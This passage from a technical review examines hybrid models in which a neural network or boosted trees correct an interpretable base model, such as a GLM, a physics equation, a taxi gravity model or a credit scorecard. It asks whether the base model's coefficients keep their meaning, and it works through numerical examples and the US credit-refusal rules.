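Here x has a constant effect β, and g can be any function of the other inputs, z. Engle, Granger, Rice and Weiss used such a model in 1986 to relate electricity use to temperature. In 1988, Robinson showed how to estimate β without choosing a formula for g. The analyst uses a flexible method to predict both y and x from z, then regresses the residuals of y on the residuals of x. This compares cases with the same z but different x.

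An unrepaired coefficient can differ from the repaired one even if the predictions are identical. Suppose y = 2x + 3z, and the four cases below are equally common.

| z | x | y | x minus its average at that z | y minus its average at that z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −7 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The last two columns give a slope of 2, the effect of changing x while z stays fixed. Post-hoc orthogonalization would regress the network's output, 3z, on x, find a trend of 1.5 and add it to the slope, giving 3.5. This is the correct average difference in predictions between cases whose x differs by one, but part of that difference comes from z. Someone who wants to know what would happen if x alone changed needs the slope of 2. The value of a physical parameter should likewise exclude the effects of whatever varies alongside it.

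Orthogonalization is harmful here because the coefficient was already identifiable. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein avoid this problem by orthogonalizing only when the network shares inputs with the regression.

But separate inputs can still contain the same information. The *deepregression* guide uses 3,504 Airbnb listings in Munich, and its inputs include the number of beds and the host's written description. A network that reads the description may be able to infer the number of beds from it. The software's automatic check looks for inputs that appear in both parts of the formula, so it would not detect this overlap. With Robinson's method, the overlap would at least be visible in the estimate of β, which becomes very uncertain when z predicts x almost perfectly because the residuals of x are then close to zero.

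The partially linear model also rules out interactions between x and z. If extra beds raise the price more in the city centre than in the suburbs, a single β can't represent that difference, and the model may predict worse than a hybrid whose network receives both x and z.

### Limiting how steep the correction can be

Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues (2026), in *LiD-GLM*, let the network use every input but limit how fast its output can change. Their model starts from an ordinary GLM and adds a correction νᵢ to each input before the coefficient multiplies it:

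weighted sum = β0 + Σ βᵢ·(xᵢ + νᵢ(x))

The analyst sets a maximum for the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the corrections can change as the inputs change. A maximum of zero reduces the model to the GLM, and a very high one leaves the network nearly unrestricted. With a single input, a coefficient of 2 and a maximum of 0.5, the slope must stay between 1 and 3 everywhere. Neither form of orthogonalization provides such a guarantee for every individual case.

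The guarantee is much weaker with several inputs, because x1 can also change the corrections to the other inputs. Suppose the coefficients are 1 for x1 and 10 for x2. With the same constant of 0.5, raising x1 by one unit could change the correction to x2 by up to 0.5. Multiplied by the coefficient of 10, that changes the prediction by up to 5, so the effect of x1 could be anywhere from about −4 to 6. Splittgerber and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't generally guarantee the direction of an input's effect and still learn complex interactions.

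In a test on the fuel economy of 385 cars, the model predicted better than the linear model. An unrestricted hybrid was slightly more accurate on average but varied more between test splits. In a version fitted to all the cars, the network's exact Lipschitz constant was 0.522, well below the limit of 0.99. Horsepower had a coefficient of −2.49, and the largest coefficient was 4.82. A constant of 0.522 would allow the effect of horsepower to shift from its coefficient by at least 0.522 × 4.82 ≈ 2.5, so it does not quite guarantee even that more horsepower means worse fuel economy. This is a worst case, and the actual effects may be much closer to the coefficient.

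To measure how well each coefficient still describes its input, the researchers first apply a version of post-hoc orthogonalization. They then calculate an R² for each input, which is the share of variance in the corrected input, xᵢ + νᵢ, that comes from xᵢ itself. On the car data, the R² values ranged from 0.94 to 0.99.

A high R² can be misleading. In their stroke model, which used records of 40,849 people, body mass index (BMI) had an R² of 1.00, yet the predictions followed a clearly curved pattern as BMI changed. The researchers attribute part of the curve to sparse data at extreme BMI values. The rest seems to come from interactions, because BMI changed the corrections to other inputs, such as hypertension and heart disease. The R² for BMI covers only the correction to BMI, so it misses these effects.

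A strict limit can also reduce accuracy, as it did on the stroke data. The best predictions there came with a maximum of about 14, which hardly constrains the slopes. A maximum of 1.16 was less accurate but still clearly improved on logistic regression. An analyst can see this trade-off by fitting the model with several limits and comparing the errors.

Splittgerber and colleagues also checked whether orthogonalization makes coefficients more stable on real data. For each split of the car data, they compared the coefficients of the 20 best models from their search over settings before and after orthogonalization. Every coefficient varied much less afterward, as one would expect if orthogonalized coefficients stay close to those of an ordinary regression on the same data. This shows that the coefficients are reproducible, which is necessary for interpreting them but doesn't make them correct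 for individual cars.

### Building corrections around the average case

NIMO, the hybrid by Xu and colleagues, defines each coefficient as the effect of an input for an average case. It first standardizes the inputs, so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then predicts

β0 + Σ xⱼ·βⱼ·(1 + gⱼ(other inputs)), with gⱼ = 0 when all the other inputs are zero

The network supplies the corrections gⱼ, which raise or lower each coefficient depending on the other inputs. When every input is at its average, all the corrections are zero and the effect of a small change in xⱼ is βⱼ.

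This effect at the average case can differ from the average effect across the population. Suppose the true formula is x1·(1 + x2²), with independent inputs. NIMO's coefficient for x1 is 1, because x2² is zero for the average case. But x2² averages 1, so the average effect of x1 is 2, and post-hoc orthogonalization would give 2. Both numbers are correct, so a reader would have to know which method produced a coefficient to interpret it.

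The average case may also be unusual. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, the outcome includes the term 3·x1·(1 + tanh(10·x2)). NIMO correctly recovers the coefficient of 3. But tanh(10·x2) rises steeply from about −1 to about 1 as x2 passes zero, so in nearly every case the term multiplies x1 by almost 0 or almost 6.

Xu and colleagues' claim that their design keeps the coefficients identifiable seems too strong, because the constraint fixes the corrections only at the average input. In the four-outcome example, each standardized input is either −1 or 1, so no case lies at the average of 0. A flexible network could output zero there and any constant at the values that do occur. It could then absorb part of a coefficient without changing any prediction. The coefficients are more trustworthy when many cases lie near the average and the network changes smoothly around it.

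Xu and colleagues compared NIMO with other methods on simulated data, training on 200 cases each time. The table gives the squared error on new cases. LassoNet combines lasso, a penalized linear regression, with a network.

| Simulation | Lasso | Network alone | LassoNet | NIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs | 3.164 | 1.109 | 0.078 | 0.024 |
| 10 inputs | 3.340 | 1.482 | 2.612 | 0.197 |
| 50 inputs | 13.122 | 13.718 | 1.738 | 0.380 |

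NIMO easily outperformed the other methods on the synthetic data, but those data came from formulas with the same structure as NIMO, which gave it an advantage. On real data, its results were closer to those of the other methods. It had the lowest error on a set of 21,263 superconductors. On Boston house prices, it clearly beat Lasso and was about as accurate as the other nonlinear models.

The design also prevents NIMO from learning a curved effect of a single input, because the correction to xⱼ can't depend on xⱼ. Xu and colleagues show this with an outcome equal to x1² + x2² + x3² plus noise. NIMO's error was 5.340, no better than Lasso's 5.307, while LassoNet's was 1.027. When they added squares and products of the inputs as extra columns, NIMO's and Lasso's errors both fell to 1.009, so the network was unnecessary once the analyst had supplied the right terms.

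## Science and engineering: a physical model corrected by machine learning

In science and engineering, the base model is often an equation from physics or chemistry whose coefficients stand for physical quantities, such as the length of a pendulum. The pendulum has only one length, so the coefficient for its length can be wrong even if the hybrid predicts every swing correctly. In the previous section, by contrast, two different coefficients could both be correct summaries of the same predictions.

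### Why engineers keep the equations

Equations reduce the amount of data a model needs, which matters when data are expensive. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, point out that running a single 250 mL mammalian cell culture costs several hundred dollars. In their example, mapping a system with three inputs takes eight experiments, one for each combination of high and low settings. If a known formula describes the effect of one input, four experiments are enough. The formula should also hold for untested values of that input, as long as the mechanism stays the same.

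In *Composed Physics- and Data-driven System Identification for Non-autonomous Systems in Control Engineering*, Götte and Timmermann (2022) warn that purely data-driven models can fail outside their training data, and that the faulty predictions can damage expensive hardware or injure people. Physical models also have errors, because engineers simplify them. A corrector is easy to train on those errors, but Götte and Timmermann note that the error it learns has no physical meaning of its own.

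### Supplying a parameter or correcting the output

Chemical engineers were combining equations with neural networks by the early 1990s. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, modeled a bioreactor with equations and used a network to estimate the parameters they could not measure. Thompson and Kramer (1994), in *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, started from a simple model of penicillin fermentation and used a network to compensate for its inaccuracy. They also forced the result to obey mass balances.

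Suppose the concentration of a chemical decays as c = 10·e^(−kt), with k = 0.1 per hour, so 0.50 units remain after 30 hours. A network that supplies k can change how fast the chemical disappears, but the concentration stays above zero. A network that instead corrects the output might add −0.6, which gives an impossible concentration of −0.1.

Only the output corrector makes an additive hybrid. Schweidtmann and colleagues expect such correctors to extrapolate poorly in general, and they attribute most of the reduction in the data needed to networks placed inside the equations. But a network that only supplies k may be unable to correct an equation that has the wrong form.

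A hybrid model can limit extrapolation errors by letting the correction shrink for unfamiliar inputs. *Embedding Theoretical Models in Neural Networks* (1992) places a default model in parallel with a radial basis function network, whose units typically respond only near particular points in the input space. Far from the training data, these units output almost nothing, so the combined prediction is close to the default model's and only about as accurate.

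### AMBIT: correcting a model of taxi trips

*AMBIT* predicts the hourly number of taxi trips between pairs of zones in New York City. Its base models include several gravity models, named by analogy with Newton's law. In general form,

trips = k × (origin's mass)^a × (destination's mass)^b / distance^β

A zone's mass represents how much travel it generates or attracts, and is measured by past trips or by its number of shops, offices and amenities. The exponent β sets how quickly travel falls with distance. If β is 1, doubling the distance halves the number of trips.

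Boosted trees then learn the residual on a log scale. If T is the gravity model's prediction and r̂ is the trees' estimate of the residual,

r = log(1 + trips) − log(1 + T)

final prediction = (1 + T) × e^r̂ − 1

A correction of 0.2 raises a prediction of 3 trips to 3.9 and a prediction of 30 to 36.9. The table shows results for October and November 2025, using training data from before August.

| Model | Average absolute error (trips) | R² |
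|---|---|---|
| Gravity, mass from shops, offices and amenities | 1.943 | −0.225 |
| Gravity, fitted as a Poisson count model | 1.749 | 0.216 |
| The same, with separate effects for zones and times | 1.685 | 0.292 |
| Hybrid: first gravity model + boosted trees | 1.104 | 0.656 |
| XGBoost alone | 1.103 | 0.659 |
| XGBoost alone, with a loss suited to counts | 1.080 | 0.697 |

The hybrid is about as accurate as XGBoost trained directly on the trips, so the gravity model makes little difference to accuracy. The gravity model's own R² is negative, so it predicts worse than giving every case the average. The π-score, the ratio of the two models' R² values, is −0.34. A base model this inaccurate seems unlikely to explain the hybrid's predictions.

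The choice of gravity model also made almost no difference to the hybrid's accuracy. *AMBIT* tried five gravity models that differed widely in accuracy on their own, and the hybrid's R² was always between 0.656 and 0.663. The trees apparently compensate for whatever the gravity model gets wrong, so the hybrid's accuracy is no evidence that its gravity model is right.

The physical model might still help the hybrid predict in places absent from the training data, but the evidence is weak. With 10% of zones withheld from training, the hybrid's R² was 0.214, compared with 0.152 for XGBoost alone. But with a whole borough or Newark airport withheld at a time, XGBoost had the lower average error in four of six cases.

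*AMBIT* explains the correction with SHAP, which ranks distance, the density of amenities and time of day among the main influences. Greater distance sometimes raises the correction because the gravity model lowers its predictions for distant zones, and the trees reverse some of that reduction where it is too large. This effect doesn't mean that people prefer long taxi rides. To find how the hybrid responds to distance, a reader has to combine β with the correction, as with persistence in the corrected ARIMA model.

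The trees take both distance and the gravity model's prediction as inputs, and the prediction itself depends on distance. SHAP may split the credit for distance's effect between the two, so *AMBIT* treats the rankings as qualitative. Removing the prediction from the inputs would make the explanation clearer. Doing so raised the average error only from 1.104 to 1.107.

In another version, the trees could not increase the correction as distance increased. The average error was 1.102, so the constraint did not measurably reduce accuracy. Predicted trips could still rise with distance, even though both parts of the model now fall or stay level as the distance input increases. The trees also receive the zones' coordinates, which determine the distance, and possibly the gravity prediction, and they could use those inputs to raise the correction for distant zones. This may be why accuracy did not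 fall when the constraint ruled out the upward corrections seen in the SHAP values.

### Wrong parameters, accurate predictions

Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, studies what happens to physical parameters when the corrector is very flexible. One of the tests is a simulated pendulum that follows

acceleration = −(2πω)² × sin(angle) − 0.5 × angular velocity

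The base model contains only the first term, for gravity, and has to estimate ω, the number of small swings per second. The network should learn the second term, for friction. The hybrid adds the two accelerations and computes the motion from the sum.

The true ω is 2/3, which makes the gravity term −17.5 × sin(angle). If training settles on 0.5 instead, the term becomes −9.9 × sin(angle). The network can supply the missing −7.7 × sin(angle) along with the friction, and every prediction stays the same. But an engineer who calculated the pendulum's length from ω would get 0.99 metres instead of 0.56.

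Semi-structured networks have the same identifiability problem. Schweidtmann and colleagues describe freezing the base model before training the corrector as the usual practice, but this solves only part of the problem. Suppose a spring's force is 10x + 2x³, where x is how far someone stretches it, and the base model is kx. Stretching and compressing the spring by 1 gives forces of ±12, so the engineer estimates k as 12. Stretching and compressing it by 2 gives ±36 and an estimate of 18. The spring's stiffness near its resting position is 10, so both estimates are wrong before anyone trains a corrector. The corrector can repair the predictions in both experiments, but k stays frozen at the wrong value.

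A network that supplies a parameter can fail in a similar way. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, simulated an epidemic in which a network inferred the changing transmission rate from the number of infected people. A conventional hybrid model reproduced the epidemic curves with errors of at most 1.1%, but its estimate of the transmission rate was off by about 20%.

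Their own method, which estimates how well the data determine each parameter and favours small networks, reduced the error in the transmission rate to 0.16%, but it needed varied data. With one outbreak, the widest confidence interval was 1,757% of the estimate. Observing that outbreak for longer reduced this to 474%, while using two outbreaks with different starting conditions reduced it to 17%. Varied data alone were not enough, because the conventional hybrid used the same two outbreaks.

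### Penalizing large corrections

A common remedy is to penalize the size of the correction during training. For the pendulum, this favours the true ω, because the network then has only friction left to learn. For the spring, it favours 12 or 18 over 10, because the best-fitting line leaves the smallest correction. This probably explains why, in Takeishi's test on an oscillator whose restoring force also has a linear and a cubic part, the penalty left an error of 0.187 in the linear coefficient, compared with 0.013 for Takeishi's method.

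In *OrthoReg*, Richter and Kilbertus (2026) found another problem, which arises when the analyst also penalizes the physical coefficients to select a few terms from a long list. Suppose the true equation is the sum of two uncorrelated terms, both on the list. With a penalty weight of 0.5 on the coefficients and 1 on the correction, their formula gives each term a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1, and the network contributes another 0.25 of each, relearning physics that the base model could have expressed completely. Richter and Kilbertus instead penalize any overlap between the network's output and the listed terms.

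### Sharpness-aware training

Takeishi's method favours simple corrections, whatever their size. It assumes that if a physical parameter is wrong, the network must learn a more complicated correction, which requires precisely tuned weights. Small changes to those weights would sharply increase the error. With the right parameter, the error should stay low over a wider range of weights, which researchers call a flat minimum.

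To find flat minima, the software begins each training step by making the small change to the network's weights that would increase the error most. It calculates there how the weights and physical parameters should move to reduce the error, then restores the original weights and makes that move. It does not perturb the physical parameters, because if the error were flat around their values, many other values would fit equally well.

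The table compares ordinary training, a penalty on the correction and one version of Takeishi's method. When the network transforms the physical model's output instead of adding to it, the penalty applies to how much the network changes that output. Errors can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Parameter error: ordinary | Penalty | Flat minimum | Prediction error: ordinary | Penalty | Flat minimum |
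|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angles | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 | 0.091 | 0.431 | 0.082 |
| Chemical reaction and diffusion | 0.00093 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Pendulum, images | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.050 | 9.07 | 8.98 | 9.59 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.696 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

The clearest case uses real measurements from a wind tunnel. The physical model relates air pressure to the load on two fans but leaves out the effect of a movable hatch. Takeishi's method reduced the parameter error by 97% but the prediction error by only 4%, so someone who checked only the predictions would hardly have noticed that the parameter was wrong. However, the parameter's true value is unknown, and Takeishi measured the error against a value suggested by the researchers who published the data.

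With ordinary training, the estimate of the pendulum's ω was off by only about 3%, so a flexible corrector doesn't always make the parameter inaccurate. The penalty gave the most accurate ω but made the predictions almost five times worse, probably because it also suppressed the friction correction. An engineer could keep that ω and retrain the network without the penalty.

Takeishi also derives a condition for the method to find the right parameter. A wrong value may fit the data slightly better with the network's help, and this advantage must be smaller than the penalty for needing more finely tuned weights. Takeishi does not show which real systems meet the condition, and says that the method can't guarantee correct parameters without further assumptions about how the data arise. The oscillator result is encouraging but unexplained, since a cubic curve isn't obviously easier for a network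 to learn than the same curve with its linear trend removed.

### Correctors that cannot imitate the physical model

Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, restrict the corrector itself. They set two conditions, which have to hold for every possible setting of both parts:

- The corrector's output is orthogonal to the physical model's output, meaning that their product averages zero over time.
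- The corrector's output is also orthogonal to any change in the physical model's output that comes from a small change in its parameters.

Under the first condition, the best-fitting correction is zero whenever the physical model is exactly right. Under the second, the hybrid has the same physical parameters as the physical model fitted alone, so joint fitting is unnecessary.

Kuang and Lin demonstrate this on a simulated pendulum driven by a motor. Their physical model is linear, so if the motor's torque varies as cos(ωt), the predicted motion has the same frequency. They build the corrector from polynomials that turn this wave into waves at three, five or more times the frequency. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal over a long enough experiment, so the corrector can't reproduce any part of the linear model's output.

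This guarantee covers only single waves of one fixed amplitude. The first polynomial is 4u³ − 3u, where u is the torque divided by that amplitude. At full amplitude, it turns cos(θ) into cos(3θ). At half the amplitude, it gives 0.125·cos(3θ) − 1.125·cos(θ), whose second term has the original frequency, so the corrector can imitate the physical model. Kuang and Lin estimate the physical parameter from a single wave but train the corrector on irregular torques, which the guarantee does not cover.

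With a moderate torque, the correction reduced the error on new data from 12.5% to 6.3% of the signal's size. With a large torque, the pendulum swung over the top, which a linear model can't describe, and the error fell only from 89% to 82%. Kuang and Lin consider this failure desirable because it reveals that the physical model is wrong, which an unrestricted network might have hidden. An engineer who only needs accurate predictions would prefer the unrestricted network.

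Even with the moderate torque, the estimate of the pendulum's damping was wrong. Re-estimating the damping after the correction changed it by 0.00030, or 0.047%, which implies an estimate of about 0.64, compared with a true value of 0.5 in the simulation. The corrector barely changed the estimate, as intended, so the error came from the linear model, as it did for the spring's stiffness.

### When a parameter keeps its physical meaning

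Statisticians met this problem earlier, when calibrating computer simulations. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed adding a flexible error term to a simulation while estimating the simulation's parameters. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the initial assumptions about the error can keep influencing the estimated parameters however much data the analyst collects. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) concludes that analysts should not expect parameters estimated this way to have a physical interpretation if the simulation has errors.

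*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) distinguishes physical parameters, which have a true value that the analyst wants to find, from tuning parameters, which only have to make the model fit. A flexible correction can turn a physical parameter into a tuning parameter. AMBIT's β, for example, is still called distance decay, but the trees can offset almost any value of it.

The safest way to preserve a parameter's meaning is to measure it separately and fix its value, so that the corrector can change the predictions but not the parameter. Kuang and Lin do this with the pendulum's natural frequency, which an engineer can calculate from the pendulum's mechanical properties, and estimate only the damping.

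Otherwise, the missing effect has to differ from the effects already in the equation, and the experiments have to show the difference. Friction depends on a pendulum's velocity and gravity on its angle, so varied swings can separate them. But if a hidden magnet also pulled the pendulum back in proportion to sin(angle), its effect would look exactly like stronger gravity. The methods above would include the magnet's pull in ω, so the length calculated from ω would be too short.

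Engineers can detect some of these errors by repeating the estimate under different conditions. For the spring, the estimate changes from 12 to 18 when the stretch doubles, which shows that it does not measure a fixed property of the spring. This test would not detect the error caused by the magnet, because the magnet changes ω by the same amount in every swing.

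## Credit scoring: a logistic scorecard corrected by boosted trees

A lender that refuses an application often has to say why, and many lenders take their reasons from a scorecard. Correcting the scorecard with boosted trees can change which applicants the lender refuses, and the scorecard's points may then no longer explain the refusals.

The framework by Kanziga and colleagues, the source of several examples in the first section, is useful for studying this problem because it reports how much the scorecard contributes to each prediction.

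### The scorecard and its correction

A scorecard is a logistic regression on grouped inputs. The lender sorts each input's values into bands and gives every band a number called its weight of evidence. To calculate it, the lender divides the share of all reliable borrowers who fall in the band by the share of all defaulters who do, then takes the natural logarithm. If a band contains 20% of reliable borrowers and 40% of defaulters, its weight of evidence is ln(0.5), or −0.69. The regression multiplies each input's weight of evidence by a coefficient and adds up the results.

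The scorecard is easy to check but inflexible. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that it assigns the same value to using 85% of available credit whether the borrower has a fifteen-year record without missed payments or a two-year record with recent missed payments. Boosted trees can treat these two borrowers differently.

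Kanziga and colleagues fit the scorecard first. They then train a few hundred shallow trees on its residuals and add a weighted version of the trees' estimate to the scorecard's probability, p:

hybrid probability = p + α × (trees' estimate)

The weight α grows with the scorecard's uncertainty, measured as 4p(1 − p). This equals 1 when p is 0.5 and approaches 0 when p is near 0 or 1. On the East African data described below, cross-validation chose

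α = 0.2 + 0.6 × 4p(1 − p)

The hybrid therefore adds 80% of the trees' estimate when p is 0.5, but only about 31% when p is 0.05. Finally, Platt scaling passes the output through a fitted logistic curve to bring the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. This does not change how the model ranks people.

The scorecard's share of a prediction is the ratio

ρ = p / (p + |α × trees' estimate|)

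Kanziga and colleagues call a prediction "fully interpretable" if ρ is at least 0.9, "partially interpretable" if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and "ML-driven" if it is below 0.7. Every prediction adds both parts, whatever its label. ρ describes one person's prediction, while the π-score describes a whole dataset.

### Accuracy

The first dataset covers 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, of whom 22% defaulted the following month. The second comes from household surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, of whom 14% had a bank account. It contains no information about default. Kanziga and colleagues use account ownership as a proxy for whether a digital lender would consider someone at all. The proxy is loose because account ownership also depends on things like whether a bank branch is nearby.

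The table shows the AUC of each model on test data.

| Data | Scorecard | XGBoost alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, default | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 |
| East Africa, account ownership | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.869 |

The hybrid clearly ranks people better than the scorecard in Taiwan and slightly better in East Africa. Its differences from XGBoost are small enough to be due to chance.

The trees helped more in a subgroup with little education, phone access or formal work. The AUC there was 0.782 for the scorecard, 0.840 for the hybrid and 0.856 for XGBoost. These figures are imprecise because only about 37 of the 1,559 people in the subgroup had an account.

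A lender could therefore keep its scorecard and still get roughly the accuracy of a black box. But the scorecard may no longer explain the decisions, and ρ is supposed to help determine whether it does.

### What ρ measures

If the trees add 0.05 to a scorecard probability of 0.90, ρ is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and the prediction counts as fully interpretable. If they add the same 0.05 to a probability of 0.05, ρ is 0.50 and the prediction counts as ML-driven. The two corrections are also equally large in log-odds, since each multiplies the odds by about 2.1, so the classifications differ only because the scorecard's starting probabilities differ.

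The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst predicts. A 0.90 chance of default is a 0.10 chance of repayment, and the same correction lowers that chance to 0.05. ρ is then 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, so the prediction changes from fully interpretable to ML-driven even though the model has not changed.

Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest a log-odds version as future work. That version would treat default and repayment alike, but when the scorecard predicts a probability of 0.50, its log-odds are zero, so its share would be zero however small the correction was.

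The next table shows how many people fall into each region and how often the predicted outcome occurred there.

| Region | Taiwan: share of people | Taiwan: defaulted | East Africa: share of people | East Africa: had an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully interpretable | 6.3% | 69.5% | 6.4% | 53.8% |
| Partially interpretable | 28.6% | 33.4% | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| ML-driven | 65.1% | 12.5% | 59.4% | 6.5% |

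Kanziga and colleagues conclude that the scorecard still governs the highest-stakes decisions, because the riskiest borrowers are in the fully interpretable region. They note that these borrowers are there partly because the formula gives a high ρ to anyone with a high scorecard probability.

The conclusion looks weak even apart from that. The fully interpretable region in Taiwan is so small that it contains only about a fifth of the people who defaulted. In East Africa, the people with the highest rates are those most likely to have an account, and a lender using this model would be most likely to accept them. Most of the people the lender turned away would be in the other two regions.

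### How much of the correction undoes the class weighting

Part of the trees' correction lowers probabilities that were inflated by how the scorecard was fitted, rather than capturing something the scorecard misses about a borrower. Only 14% of people in the East African data have an account, so Kanziga and colleagues weight them more heavily when fitting the scorecard, giving people with and without accounts equal total influence. This multiplies the predicted odds of having an account by about 6.1, so someone with a true 5% chance gets a scorecard probability of about 24%.

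As a check, Kanziga and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the scorecard without any trees, using the East African data. The table shows the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.158 |
| Scorecard, recalibrated | 0.088 |
| Hybrid before recalibration | 0.092 |
| Hybrid, recalibrated | 0.085 |

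Recalibration alone produces 96% of the improvement from 0.158 to 0.085. Kanziga and colleagues therefore credit the better probabilities to recalibration and only the better ranking to the trees.

In the table, the trees reduce the Brier score by 0.066 before recalibration, but by only 0.003 once both models are recalibrated. Most of the correction's effect on squared error therefore seems to come from undoing the weighting. There is no matching test for Taiwan, where the weighting would multiply the odds by about 3.5.

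This affects ρ because the formula attributes the whole correction to the black box. Suppose the weighting were the scorecard's only source of error, and the trees learned only to reverse it. For the person with a true 5% chance, the trees would estimate a residual of −0.19. The weight at that point is 0.64, so the correction would be −0.12 and ρ would be 0.66, which is in the ML-driven region. By the same calculation, everyone with a true chance between about 3% and 27% would be in that region, although the trees would add no information about any of them.

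The fact that 59% of East African respondents fall in that region is therefore poor evidence that the scorecard misses something important about most people. A lender could avoid the problem by recalibrating the scorecard before computing the residuals. The remaining corrections would then reflect patterns the scorecard had missed, or noise.

### Who falls in the ML-driven region

Kanziga and colleagues also checked whether some groups were more likely than others to receive ML-driven predictions in the East African data.

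| Comparison | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and rural | 48.2% | 66.4% | 18 points |
| Secondary education or more, and primary or less | 35.9% | 68.3% | 32 points |
| Kenya and Uganda | 48.4% | 70.2% | 22 points |
| Men and women | 59.5% | 59.4% | None |

If these predictions are harder to explain, people with less education are almost twice as likely to receive an opaque decision. A standard fairness audit would miss this because it compares only approvals and errors. Kanziga and colleagues recommend that financial supervisors ask lenders for such figures by group, which seems sensible for any measure of opacity.

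However, the size and even the direction of the gaps may depend on ρ. Suppose the scorecard gives one person a 0.10 chance of having an account and another a 0.80 chance, and the trees lower both by 0.05. The ratios are 0.67 and 0.94, so only the first prediction is ML-driven. If the model instead predicted *not* having an account, the ratios would be 0.95 and 0.80, and the first person's prediction would appear more interpretable.

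Low predicted probabilities can't explain all of the gaps in ρ. The model predicts account ownership less than half as often for women as for men, yet there is no gap in ρ between them. The subgroup with little education, phone access or formal work had a slightly higher average ρ than the whole sample (0.718 compared with 0.703). Kanziga and colleagues attribute this to the scorecard being so confident about these people that the trees get little weight. Finding out how much of the gaps is real would require recomputing them with a recalibrated scorecard and a measure that doesn't change when the outcome is reversed.

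Kanziga and colleagues used SHAP and found that the trees relied most on lack of a phone, age, being the head of a household, and living in Kenya or Rwanda in the ML-driven region. The scorecard already uses all of these inputs, so the trees are using the same information in a different way. Living in Kenya, for example, lowered the trees' estimate by 0.055 on average in this region. Kanziga and colleagues think the scorecard's coefficient for Kenya mostly reflects better-connected Kenyans and is too high for the others. If so, the scorecard alone doesn't show the effect of living in Kenya.

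### A refusal caused by the correction

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 0.20. The scorecard gives an applicant a risk of 0.18. The trees estimate a residual of 0.09, and the formula above gives a weight of 0.55, so the correction is 0.05. The hybrid's estimate is 0.23, so the lender refuses the loan. For simplicity, we assume these probabilities need no recalibration.

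The ratio ρ is 0.18/0.23, or 0.78, and the label is "partially interpretable". The scorecard alone would have approved this applicant. The correction caused the refusal, so the scorecard's points do not explain it. A manager who sees the label might reasonably but wrongly think that the scorecard accounts for most of the decision.

Another applicant has a scorecard risk of 0.05, and the trees add 0.05. ρ is only 0.50, so the prediction counts as ML-driven, but the lender approves the loan with or without the trees. ρ therefore ranks these two applicants in the wrong order for anyone who has to explain the decisions.

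A more useful check would be to set the trees' correction to zero and record whether the decision changes. The lender could then count the refusals the trees caused and compare the numbers across groups. This works only if the scorecard's own probabilities are accurate. If class weighting has inflated them, comparing them with a cut-off of 0.20 means little.

### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

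In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant has a right to them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

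A notice based only on the scorecard could easily break this rule in the example above, because the scorecard's least favourable factors may not be the ones that caused the refusal. The CFPB interpretation also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement. The reasons they give must come from the component that the applicant failed, or from both if the score fell in a grey area and a person then decided. By analogy, the trees would have to supply at least some of the reasons, although the passage was not written for two models added together.

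The duty is otherwise fairly light, because a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can give "length of residence" as a reason. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. It also allows several methods of choosing them. For example, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns against treating these examples as a precise definition of a principal reason, because the idea is ambiguous.

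The CFPB issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on giving reasons for decisions made by complex algorithms, but withdrew both documents in May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the statute and from Regulation B.

Federal lending rules now make it harder to challenge unequal exposure to opaque decisions. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes an April 2026 rule that removed the "effects test", which had allowed a practice to be found discriminatory because of its effects, without proof of intent. The change took effect on July 21, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback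 of Fair Lending Protections* that two organizations challenged it in court on October 29. Even under the old test, a rural or educational gap like the one in East Africa would have mattered only if it also affected a protected group, such as a racial minority.

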